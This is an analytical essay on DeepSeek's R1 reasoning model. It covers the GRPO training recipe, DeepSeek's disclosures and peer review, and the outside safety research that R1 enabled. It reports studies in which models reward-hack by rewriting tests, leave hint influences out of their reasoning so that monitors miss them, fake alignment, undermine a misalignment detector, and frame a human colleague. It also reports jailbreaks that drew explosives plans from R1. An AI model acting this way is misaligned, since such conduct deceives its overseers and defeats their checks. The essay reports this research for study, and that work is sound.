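$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

Here *ρ*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the updated model would write attempt *i*, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2, making a correct attempt more than 1.2 times as likely does not raise the objective further, which limits how much a lucky answer can change the model at once. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and *β* sets the penalty for that difference.

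GRPO's main attraction is that it needs fewer computing resources. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, similar in size to the model, to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. This prediction is hard when the model often changes its approach partway through, and the extra network takes up a lot of memory. In DeepSeek's tests on a smaller model, the older algorithm came close to matching GRPO only after careful tuning.

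In the January 2025 version of their paper, Guo and colleagues reported that R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The revised version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a final score of 77.9%, as does Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper. The difference is about one problem on a fifteen-problem exam. DeepSeek may have trained the model for longer, since the revised version describes a jump in performance after about 8,200 steps, when the company doubled the maximum length of an attempt. Both figures are close to the 74% that OpenAI had reported for o1. R1-Zero did worse than o1 in programming, scoring 50% on LiveCodeBench against o1's 63%.

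During training, the model's answers also grew longer, and it checked earlier steps and tried alternative approaches more often. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. DeepSeek had not shown the model examples of this behaviour, which is the best evidence in the paper that the scoring alone could produce it. However, V3-Base's pretraining data included plenty of human reasoning, so RL may have strengthened existing habits.

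### The recipe for R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, which was often hard to read, and it was poor at general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

DeepSeek began R1's training by fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand long, readable examples of reasoning. To make these, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct answers in a more natural style. A language model then rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this largely for commercial reasons, having found that users preferred reasoning that sounded like a person thinking aloud. The company acknowledged that this style might lead people to trust the model too much.

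DeepSeek then used RL on questions with checkable answers, as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the reasoning more readable.

DeepSeek then used the resulting model to write new training examples. It sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct and readable ones, which gave about 600,000 examples. It added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on the whole set.

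The last stage was a second round of RL. A program continued to score mathematics and code, while neural networks scored general answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these networks only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. In the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 tests how a model answers general requests. Another AI model compares its answers with a standard set.

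| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After RL on checkable questions | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After the second round of RL (R1) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Most of R1's training recipe therefore served to make a strong reasoner pleasant to use. RL alone had brought R1-Zero within two points of R1's mathematics score, so a developer who cared only about mathematics could have stopped there and would have had less to copy.

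In the last stage of the recipe, the network that scored safety read the whole response, including the chain of thought, while the one that scored helpfulness read only the final summary. OpenAI had said that training the chain of thought this way would make it less useful for monitoring. R1's reasoning may therefore reveal less than R1-Zero's about what drives its answers on sensitive subjects. Outside researchers know to test for this because DeepSeek described the reward, and they can do so because it released both models. For o1, they had only OpenAI's general statement.

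### The six smaller models

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve six smaller models that other companies had released with open weights. It fine-tuned them on the 800,000 examples without RL, a form of distillation. Four of the models were versions of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and two were versions of Meta's Llama. The Qwen models ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion weights and scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on AIME, from smallest to largest. The Llama models scored 50.4% with 8 billion weights and 70.0% with 70 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, a cheaper model in the o1 series, scored 63.6%.

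DeepSeek then compared distillation with its own RL recipe, applied directly to a small model. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model scored 47.0% on AIME. The model of the same size trained on R1's examples scored 72.6% and also did better on the other three tests. Guo and colleagues concluded that small models need enormous compute to learn through RL and may still not match distilled ones.

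This is only one comparison at one model size, but it suggests that a developer who could afford only small models gained more from R1's outputs than from the account of how DeepSeek trained it. Those outputs were available because DeepSeek had released the weights and allowed distillation, which it could have done without publishing the method. OpenAI had kept similar material from its competitors by hiding o1's chain of thought.

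### What DeepSeek held back

DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", but it did not release the training data and hardly described it in its January paper. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) welcomed the detail about training but called the missing data frustrating in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, soon set out to rebuild the missing parts of the pipeline and release them with full data.

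The January paper also omitted important settings. It gave the GRPO formula but no value for *ε*, *β* or the number of attempts per question. The longer version, published in September, has these numbers. In R1's first round of RL, DeepSeek set *ε* to 10, compared with the 0.2 common elsewhere, which allows an attempt to become eleven times as likely before the limit applies. Guo and colleagues wrote that the setting "plays a crucial role", because a low value damaged performance and a high one could make training unstable. Anyone working from the January paper had to discover this on their own. In the terms used earlier, DeepSeek published something between the idea and the full recipe in January, and came much closer to the full recipe in September.

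The January paper reported two failures, which companies seldom do. DeepSeek had tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was right, and the model learned to exploit the scoring. It had also tried the kind of search that chess and Go programs use, but language offers far too many possible continuations, and DeepSeek could not train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search. DeepSeek cautioned that others might still make these approaches work. The report of these failures was still useful to followers, since both approaches were among the leading guesses about o1's method.

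The *Nature* version added a description of the RL questions by type, including about 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. It explained that DeepSeek had left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. DeepSeek still did not publish the questions themselves. The *Nature* version also gave the cost of training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a news report reprinted from *Nature*, DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on training R1, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

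### Peer review and the safety report

Eight referees reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, and R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to their comments, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and added information about its data and safety. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that without more publication of this kind, it would be very hard to judge whether such systems were dangerous. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* described DeepSeek's decision to let outside scientists question the work as rare for an AI company.

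The safety report was the most important addition for the argument about disclosure. The January paper contained no safety tests and mentioned safety only in passing, for example to explain that safety training had made R1 refuse some Chinese factual questions, which cut its score on one test from over 70% to 63.7%. The later report covers several languages and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards ("jailbreaks"). Guo and colleagues judged R1's own safety moderate, about the same as that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They rated its safety much higher when R1 ran with DeepSeek's separate system for filtering risky requests and answers.

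That filter protects people who use DeepSeek's own service, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. DeepSeek acknowledged in the paper that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more practical, and that further fine-tuning could weaken the model's safeguards. By the time the paper appeared, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times. Review eight months after the weights were released can still help researchers and later developers, but it cannot affect the decision to release them. A commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which its author introduced in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, objected to the opaque training data and the limited safety tests.

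The referees also asked about copying. OpenAI had suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, and a dispute followed. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base had trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included that text on purpose.

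Two researchers found this believable. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the reply as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Tunstall could not be certain, but said other laboratories' replications suggested the recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy, but they cannot prove what it did. DeepSeek is unlikely to have copied o1's raw reasoning, because OpenAI did not show it. DeepSeek could settle more of the question by letting an outsider inspect the training data.

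### How long secrecy held others back

DeepSeek had a working reasoning model well before it published the method. It put a preview online on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview came out, and said the model performed at the level of o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems (DeepSeek, 2024). Users could read the model's reasoning as it appeared. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* (2024) noted that DeepSeek had not yet described the model or its training in detail. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, the preview was smaller than R1 and used a different base model, so DeepSeek had apparently got reasoning training to work at least twice.

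Other companies released reasoning models at around the same time. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview in 2024, and it scored 50% on AIME in DeepSeek's tests. Mercer and colleagues list two more from Chinese companies, one from iFlytek on 15 January 2025 and Kimi k1.5 from Moonshot AI on 20 January. Moonshot also used RL, and reported 77.5% on AIME against R1's 79.8%. Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day as R1, so Moonshot could not have taken its method from DeepSeek's paper.

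These dates put a limit on what OpenAI gained by withholding the recipe after it announced o1. DeepSeek matched o1-preview on mathematics in about ten weeks. DeepSeek and Moonshot each took 130 days to match the AIME score that OpenAI published for the full o1. Secrecy can account for only part of those periods, because both companies would have needed time to train and test their models even with OpenAI's recipe.

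The delay is longer if we count from when OpenAI discovered the method. If Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months between having a capability and announcing it held for o1, OpenAI's total lead over DeepSeek and Moonshot was roughly seven to thirteen months. To protect such a lead, a company would have to hide the model's existence as well as its training method, which is difficult if it makes its money by selling access to models.

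It is also unclear how independent these discoveries were. The labs all knew from OpenAI that RL on reasoning worked and improved with more compute, and that may have been most of what they needed to know. They had read the same published research, and their base models had probably all been trained on web text that included output from OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek may not have needed the announcement, since its researchers were already applying RL to mathematical reasoning before o1 appeared, work that produced GRPO. The release dates do not show when DeepSeek or Moonshot began the projects that led to R1 and Kimi k1.5. If they began before September 2024, even total silence from OpenAI would have delayed them less than the dates suggest.

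The dates also do not show whether OpenAI used its lead for safety work, as the argument against disclosure requires. OpenAI released the reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and said that the model checked its reasoning against safety policies. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that safety work depended on the four-month lead.

The main limitation of this evidence is that it comes from companies that succeeded. DeepSeek and Moonshot had skilled researchers and enough chips to train large models, so they were at the strong end of Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" or beyond it. Publication probably matters more to weaker developers in that zone, and nobody knows how many of them were stuck in January 2025 or how long they would have stayed stuck. Within five days of R1's release, though, a team in Hong Kong had reproduced the basic effect in a model with 7 billion weights, using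 only 8,000 mathematics problems.

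## Safety research that R1 made possible

Supporters of disclosure argue that publishing a new training method lets outside researchers keep pace with it. R1 is a good test of this argument because DeepSeek released several things at once, and researchers used them in different ways. Some only read R1's reasoning, others downloaded the weights to study a model's internals, and a third group trained their own small reasoning models. The third group most needed a published method.

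### Reading what the model wrote

Researchers often test a chain of thought by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with an added remark, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor's influence. If it doesn't, anyone monitoring the reasoning would be misled about what drove the answer.

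In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested whether R1 and reasoning models from Google and Alibaba acknowledge the influence when a professor's opinion changes their answers. R1's reasoning did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base. The rate was 68% for Google's reasoning model and 47% for Alibaba's, while no non-reasoning model exceeded 13%.

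The influence of other hints was harder to detect. In one test, the prompt put a black square beside the right answer in each solved example and beside one option of the real question. R1 acknowledged the square in only 25% of the cases where it switched to the marked option. When a user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model gave that as its reason for changing its answer. R1's reasoning revealed what had influenced its answers much better than an older model's did, but a monitor that relied on it would still have missed many cases.

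The first version of Chua and Evans's study came out in January 2025, four months after o1 and just before R1, which they added in a revision. Google and Alibaba already let people read their models' reasoning, so Chua and Evans could begin without waiting for DeepSeek. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run the same test properly on o1, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

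DeepSeek's account of its method improved Chua and Evans's study by confirming that R1 and V3 had the same base model. This let them attribute the difference between the two models to later training, but they could only suspect that Google's pair of models shared a base.

The account also suggested an explanation. DeepSeek had mostly rewarded R1 for correct final answers, whereas developers of older chatbots often used a neural network to score the whole response, including the reasoning. Such a network might give a lower score to a response that mentions an odd hint. Chua and Evans could not access companies' own scoring networks, so they asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses that reached the same answer. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response that hid the hint in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on which model wrote the responses. This is only indirect evidence, but it supports OpenAI's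 worry about training a chain of thought to please users.

Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 with six kinds of hint and published it as "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think". R1 acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 39% of the time, compared with 25% for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So R1 was useful to safety researchers at a rival company too.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with open weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for a ByteDance model to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Anthropic had reported. In other work, Young had found that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, too little to explain the gap. A single percentage for R1 therefore depends heavily on how researchers run the test,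 which came to light only because a second team had access to the same model.

Young also searched the responses for words that acknowledged a hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. People who can see only a model's answers would therefore miss most of these acknowledgments.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), published three months after R1, sorts the model's chains of thought into typical parts. It also reports that when R1 processed very long texts, including its own reasoning, it sometimes wrote incoherent passages and ignored the user's instructions. This matters for monitoring because the hardest tasks tend to produce the longest reasoning.

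### Looking inside the model

Reading a chain of thought doesn't reveal which parts of it affected the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues investigated this in *Thought Anchors* (2025), using one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, a version of Qwen with 14 billion weights. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The attempts averaged 144 sentences.

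The first method was to rerun the reasoning from each sentence onwards, generating 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that began without it. Continuations that replaced the sentence with one that meant much the same thing were discarded. If the final answers differed a lot between the two sets, the sentence mattered. Sentences that made a plan or went back on an earlier step mattered more than sentences that did calculations. A calculation may be essential, but once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually redo the calculation if that sentence is removed.

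The other two methods needed access to the model's internal workings. Components called attention heads determine which earlier words a transformer draws on. Bogdan and colleagues found heads that concentrated on a few earlier sentences, again mostly ones about planning or checking. They then blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results agreed with the first method's in 19 of the 20 attempts, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

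A monitor with limited time might do well to read the planning sentences first, although ten mathematics problems are too small a sample to be sure. The smaller models also had no RL of their own, so findings about their internals may not hold for R1, which is too large for most academic groups to study this way. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), a search for internal directions that researchers can adjust to change how a model reasons, has the same limitation because it used the 14-billion-weight Qwen and an 8-billion-weight Llama.

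Both studies needed model weights but not DeepSeek's training recipe. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that research on a model's internal mechanisms is impossible with a closed model.

### Training small models to see what goes wrong

Researchers can't tell from finished weights when a fault appeared during training or what would have prevented it, so they have to train models themselves. Several groups did this with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, or with a similar algorithm.

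*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) offers a way to detect reward hacking, based on the idea that a model needs less of its reasoning to get a good score once it has found a loophole. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and tracked how much of its reasoning it needed. With GRPO, the model needed much less when it began to exploit a loophole, and slightly more when the task had no loophole it could use. The main experiments used a different RL algorithm and showed the same pattern for the hacking model.

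In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied where reward hacking comes from. They gave a model a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model received one file for its solution and another containing the test. It could solve the puzzle, change the target, or rewrite the test so that every answer passed. Training rewarded the model for passing the test. The researchers also checked the arithmetic separately, and the model never learned of this check.

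Of eight models that went straight into RL, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then tried fine-tuning the models before RL on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these passed because o4-mini had cheated. After this, two models of 7 and 8 billion weights that had previously solved the puzzles properly cheated in more than 96% of their final attempts. A Llama model of similar size did not. Some of the cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems.

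This matters to anyone who copies R1's training method, because DeepSeek filtered its training examples in a similar way. If the program that checks correctness has a loophole, a filter like this will let through examples that exploit it. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether that happened with R1, but other developers now know to look for it.

Another worry is that training may produce reasoning that has little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting a model's reasoning short at each point and making it answer immediately. Their score for causal importance is:

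$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T)$$

*T* is the length of the reasoning in tokens (words or pieces of words), *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* tokens, and *p*<sub>T</sub> is its probability after all of them. *JS* measures the difference between the two probabilities. The score is close to zero if the model is already 95% likely to give its answer after one word of reasoning and still 95% likely at the end, and high if the answer becomes likely only in the last few steps.

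Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on 40 kinds of task, rewarding only the final answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning to its answers fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and on 17 tasks this became harder after training. This is probably because the model didn't need to reason on these tasks. When the researchers trained it to answer directly, it did about as well on the tasks where the reasoning had become irrelevant. The reasoning reliably became more important only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

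They found that it helped to add rewards for reasoning that affected the answer and that another model could follow, and this did not reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning the model on a few good examples before RL, much as DeepSeek had done with R1, also helped. If the fine-tuning result holds for large models, R1's reasoning may be a better guide than R1-Zero's on some tasks, although R1's later safety rewards could have the opposite effect.

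*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracked monitorability during training. The researchers applied GRPO to the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, which has 1.5 billion weights, and to a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. They tested whether a second model, the monitor, could tell from the reasoning that a hint or a hidden motive had influenced the answer. The score was the share of influenced cases the monitor caught multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly cleared, so a monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72.

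Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps, when the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps it rose by at most another 0.09, and with mathematics alone it fell by 0.04. Better performance on tasks did not reliably bring better monitorability. Training on a mixture of subjects and then on following detailed instructions worked best. The DeepSeek model's best score was 0.566 with the instruction stage and 0.420 without it. A developer could adopt this change in the order of training quite cheaply, if it also works for much larger models.

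### How long outsiders took

The table counts the calendar months from the releases of o1 (September 2024) and R1 (January 2025) to the publication of each study.

| Study | Published | Months after o1 | Months after R1 | Possible with weights alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans, first version | January 2025 | 4 | Just before | Yes; visible reasoning was enough |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | April 2025 | 7 | 3 | Yes; visible reasoning was enough |
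| Bogdan and colleagues | June 2025 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* | June 2025 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* | October 2025 | 13 | 9 | No, it needed an RL method |
| Xiong and colleagues | February 2026 | 17 | 13 | No, it needed weights and an RL method |
| Young | March 2026 | 18 | 14 | Yes; visible reasoning was enough |
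| Khalifa and colleagues | March 2026 | 18 | 14 | No, it needed an RL method |
| Yu and colleagues | April 2026 | 19 | 15 | No, it needed an RL method |

The studies that needed the training method appeared nine months or more after R1. Designing a good experiment takes time, and some questions only became interesting after other people's results. Access was not the obstacle, since the Hong Kong team had reproduced the basic effect within five days. These dates come from a selection of studies, so earlier work with the method may exist. Even so, a developer planning its next model in the summer of 2025 could have read outside studies of R1's reasoning, but little from these groups about how training had shaped it.

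The R1 paper doesn't deserve credit for every study that used GRPO. The algorithm came from a 2024 paper, published before o1, and most of the groups that used it started from Qwen models, so in principle they could have done the same experiments if DeepSeek had released R1's weights without describing its training. But they would have lacked a reason to think the experiments were relevant to leading models. Because DeepSeek described its method, researchers know that a small model trained with GRPO has something in common with R1, which they can't say of o1 or Claude.

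The early studies relied mostly on R1's weights and visible reasoning, and the published method made those studies easier to interpret. The method contributed more to the later work, though part of the credit belongs to the 2024 paper on GRPO.

Researchers still use R1's training method, but R1 is now one model among many. Young also tested open-weight reasoning models from Alibaba, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit. For research on training, AI2's Olmo 3 is more useful than R1 because AI2 released its data, its code and copies of the model saved at each stage. Xiong and colleagues still used one of the small models derived from R1 in 2026, but Yu and colleagues and Khalifa and colleagues used none.

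### What laboratories found first

Some of the most important findings about reasoning models came from the companies that built them. In March 2025, six months after o1, OpenAI published a study of chain-of-thought monitoring. Xiong and colleagues cite it as showing that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour that its outputs conceal, and that rewarding a model for satisfying the monitor can make the reasoning less informative. If a developer trains away incriminating thoughts, the model may keep misbehaving and stop writing about it.

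Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in November 2025. Its researchers took a model that knew some ways to cheat and trained it in the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, then began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, when the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting misalignment, it tried to weaken the tool. Researchers call this spread from one kind of bad behavior to others "emergent misalignment."

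Outsiders could not have made this discovery in the same form. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the environments where laboratories observe realistic cheating are private, and that judging whether a model has really done the task there is expensive. Opponents of disclosure can fairly say that a laboratory can keep its method secret and still do valuable safety research and publish the findings.

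But a finding about one company's model may not be true of others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) wrote in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that not knowing Anthropic's training process and environments was "a blocker" for follow-up work. They had to build their own version with Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open-weight models, using an improved form of GRPO.

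They published in March 2026, four months after Anthropic. When a prompt described the loopholes, all four of their models learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Olmo models that had learned about the loopholes from artificial documents instead did this between 15% and 65% of the time, and two training runs of the same small model gave rates of 39% and 65%. A second team later had more success, as described below, so Anthropic's finding holds outside the company but not for every model and training set-up.

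Golechha and colleagues also found that some models wrote out an honest attempt at a problem and then cheated anyway, which Anthropic's study had not led them to expect. This happened more often when they increased *β*, which sets the penalty in GRPO's formula for moving away from the original model. They are cautious about the cause, but if they are right, this one setting affects how far people can trust a model's reasoning. DeepSeek left the value it used out of its January 2025 paper and supplied it eight months later. Researchers could not have checked for this problem with only an outline of the method.

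The second team was at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. It became broadly misaligned, as Anthropic's model had. They also confirmed Anthropic's finding that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented the wider misalignment, although their model still learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from this remedy, so it too may depend on the model or the environment.

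Jose and Stastny then tested whether a developer could give a model the same protection in advance, without controlling its later training. Before RL, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in software. The model seemed convinced, as it spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating.

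After RL, however, the model given the documents was more misaligned than one that had not been given them. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without them between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny think that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and bad behaviour. Tests of the model's stated beliefs gave no sign of the problem, which is worrying for developers. The study is a useful addition to Anthropic's work, and outsiders did it with an open-weight model and a published algorithm. It came ten months after Anthropic's study and two years after o1.

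### Outside ideas that reached a laboratory

The remedy that Jose and Stastny confirmed, inoculation prompting, is a plausible case of outside research affecting what a laboratory does. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues described it in *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025. They came from University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the UK AI Security Institute and McGill University.

The simplest example used answers to math questions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model both habits. If each training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model mostly learns only the capitals, and it answers in English once the instruction is removed. The instruction already makes the model answer in Spanish, so training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

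The same method also works on more harmful behavior. Models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to become generally malicious, another form of emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated this effect by adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and the models still learned to write insecure code.

A month later, Anthropic's reward-hacking study showed that the technique worked in RL, and The Decoder reports that the company was already using it to train Claude. It is hard to say how much Anthropic owed to the outside team, because an Anthropic programme had been developing the same idea. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, published their version in the same month, with two Anthropic researchers among the co-authors. They credit Tan and colleagues with proposing the name and describe the two projects as concurrent.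 Anthropic might well have adopted the technique without the outside team.

The episode is also weak support for publishing training methods. Tan and colleagues did not use R1 or its recipe. They did much of their work on GPT-4.1, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and repeated it on open-weight Qwen models. Being able to fine-tune the models was enough, and a company can allow that while keeping its training method secret.

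Outsiders do need companies to disclose how they train their models to find out whether a company has made a mistake. For example, OpenAI has warned about rewarding a model for what its reasoning looks like, and Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward signal while it was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning as well. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, argued in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier error. Outsiders could make that criticism only because Anthropic had described the errors, which research on R1 could not have revealed.

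## How capabilities spread after R1

Other developers could read DeepSeek's paper as easily as safety researchers could. If the opponents of disclosure are right, developers behind the frontier, including some careless or hostile ones, would have moved closer to it after January 2025.

### Copying the method

Several groups began rebuilding R1 soon after its release, and *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes the main early projects. Hugging Face's Open-R1 planned to distil reasoning data from R1, then train a model with RL alone, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero, and finally combine fine-tuning and RL over several stages. The project released its code and a mathematics dataset called OpenR1-Math-220k. TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, tried to reproduce R1-Zero's abilities at low cost. The Hong Kong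 team that had reproduced the basic effect within five days called its project SimpleRL-Reason.

Small models trained with R1-Zero's method scored well below R1. In April 2025, the best open 7-billion-parameter replication of R1-Zero scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. Even the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored only 55.5%.

Two larger projects appeared in March 2025. Both started from the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model, on which DeepSeek had scored 47.0% with its own RL recipe. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reached 50% in half as many training steps. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) also beat DeepSeek's result, in a tenth of the steps. Its researchers used the older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, instead of GRPO. They chose the setting that DeepSeek later found brought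 its performance close to GRPO's, and they dropped the penalty for moving away from the original model. Rewarding correct answers on a large scale seems to have mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

The *DAPO* researchers complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details, and that other groups were still struggling to reproduce their results. They then published four new techniques, along with their code and data. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team released its code, settings, data and weights. Within two months of R1's release, outsiders had published a more complete recipe than DeepSeek had. DeepSeek filled in its missing settings six months later. Others also made up for the data that DeepSeek withheld. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications, cites a public dataset of 1.4 million distilled reasoning examples, more than the 800,000 on which DeepSeek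 had fine-tuned R1. A company that publishes the idea behind a method should probably expect others to work out and publish the rest.

None of these projects produced a model as good as R1, however. The best RL replication scored more than 20 points below DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model.

### Which companies followed

It is harder to establish which companies adopted the method. ByteDance's part in *DAPO* shows that it was working on the same kind of training by March 2025. Moonshot and Alibaba had reasoning models before they could have read DeepSeek's paper, so their later models are weak evidence of its influence. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that some laboratories that followed o1 used several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations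 to train R1, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times as many.

R1's effect on what companies released is clearer. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Other Chinese companies did the same. In late 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. But CAISI also observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, likewise describes a diverse group of Chinese developers.

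By July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight and came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, since most Claude users, for example, don't go through it.

This is the increase in competitors that worried Bostrom, although some companies may be becoming less open. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Meta, which once championed open models, reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed at first. DeepSeek's example may have persuaded companies to open their weights, but most of those companies already had the staff and chips to train large models.

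### The gap between open and closed models

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how fast capabilities spread. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated it at about a year, and Time reported that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. According to Epoch AI, shortly before R1 came out, o1 scored 20 percentage points higher than the best open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored only about four points lower than o1.

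Researchers have measured the lag in several ways since then.

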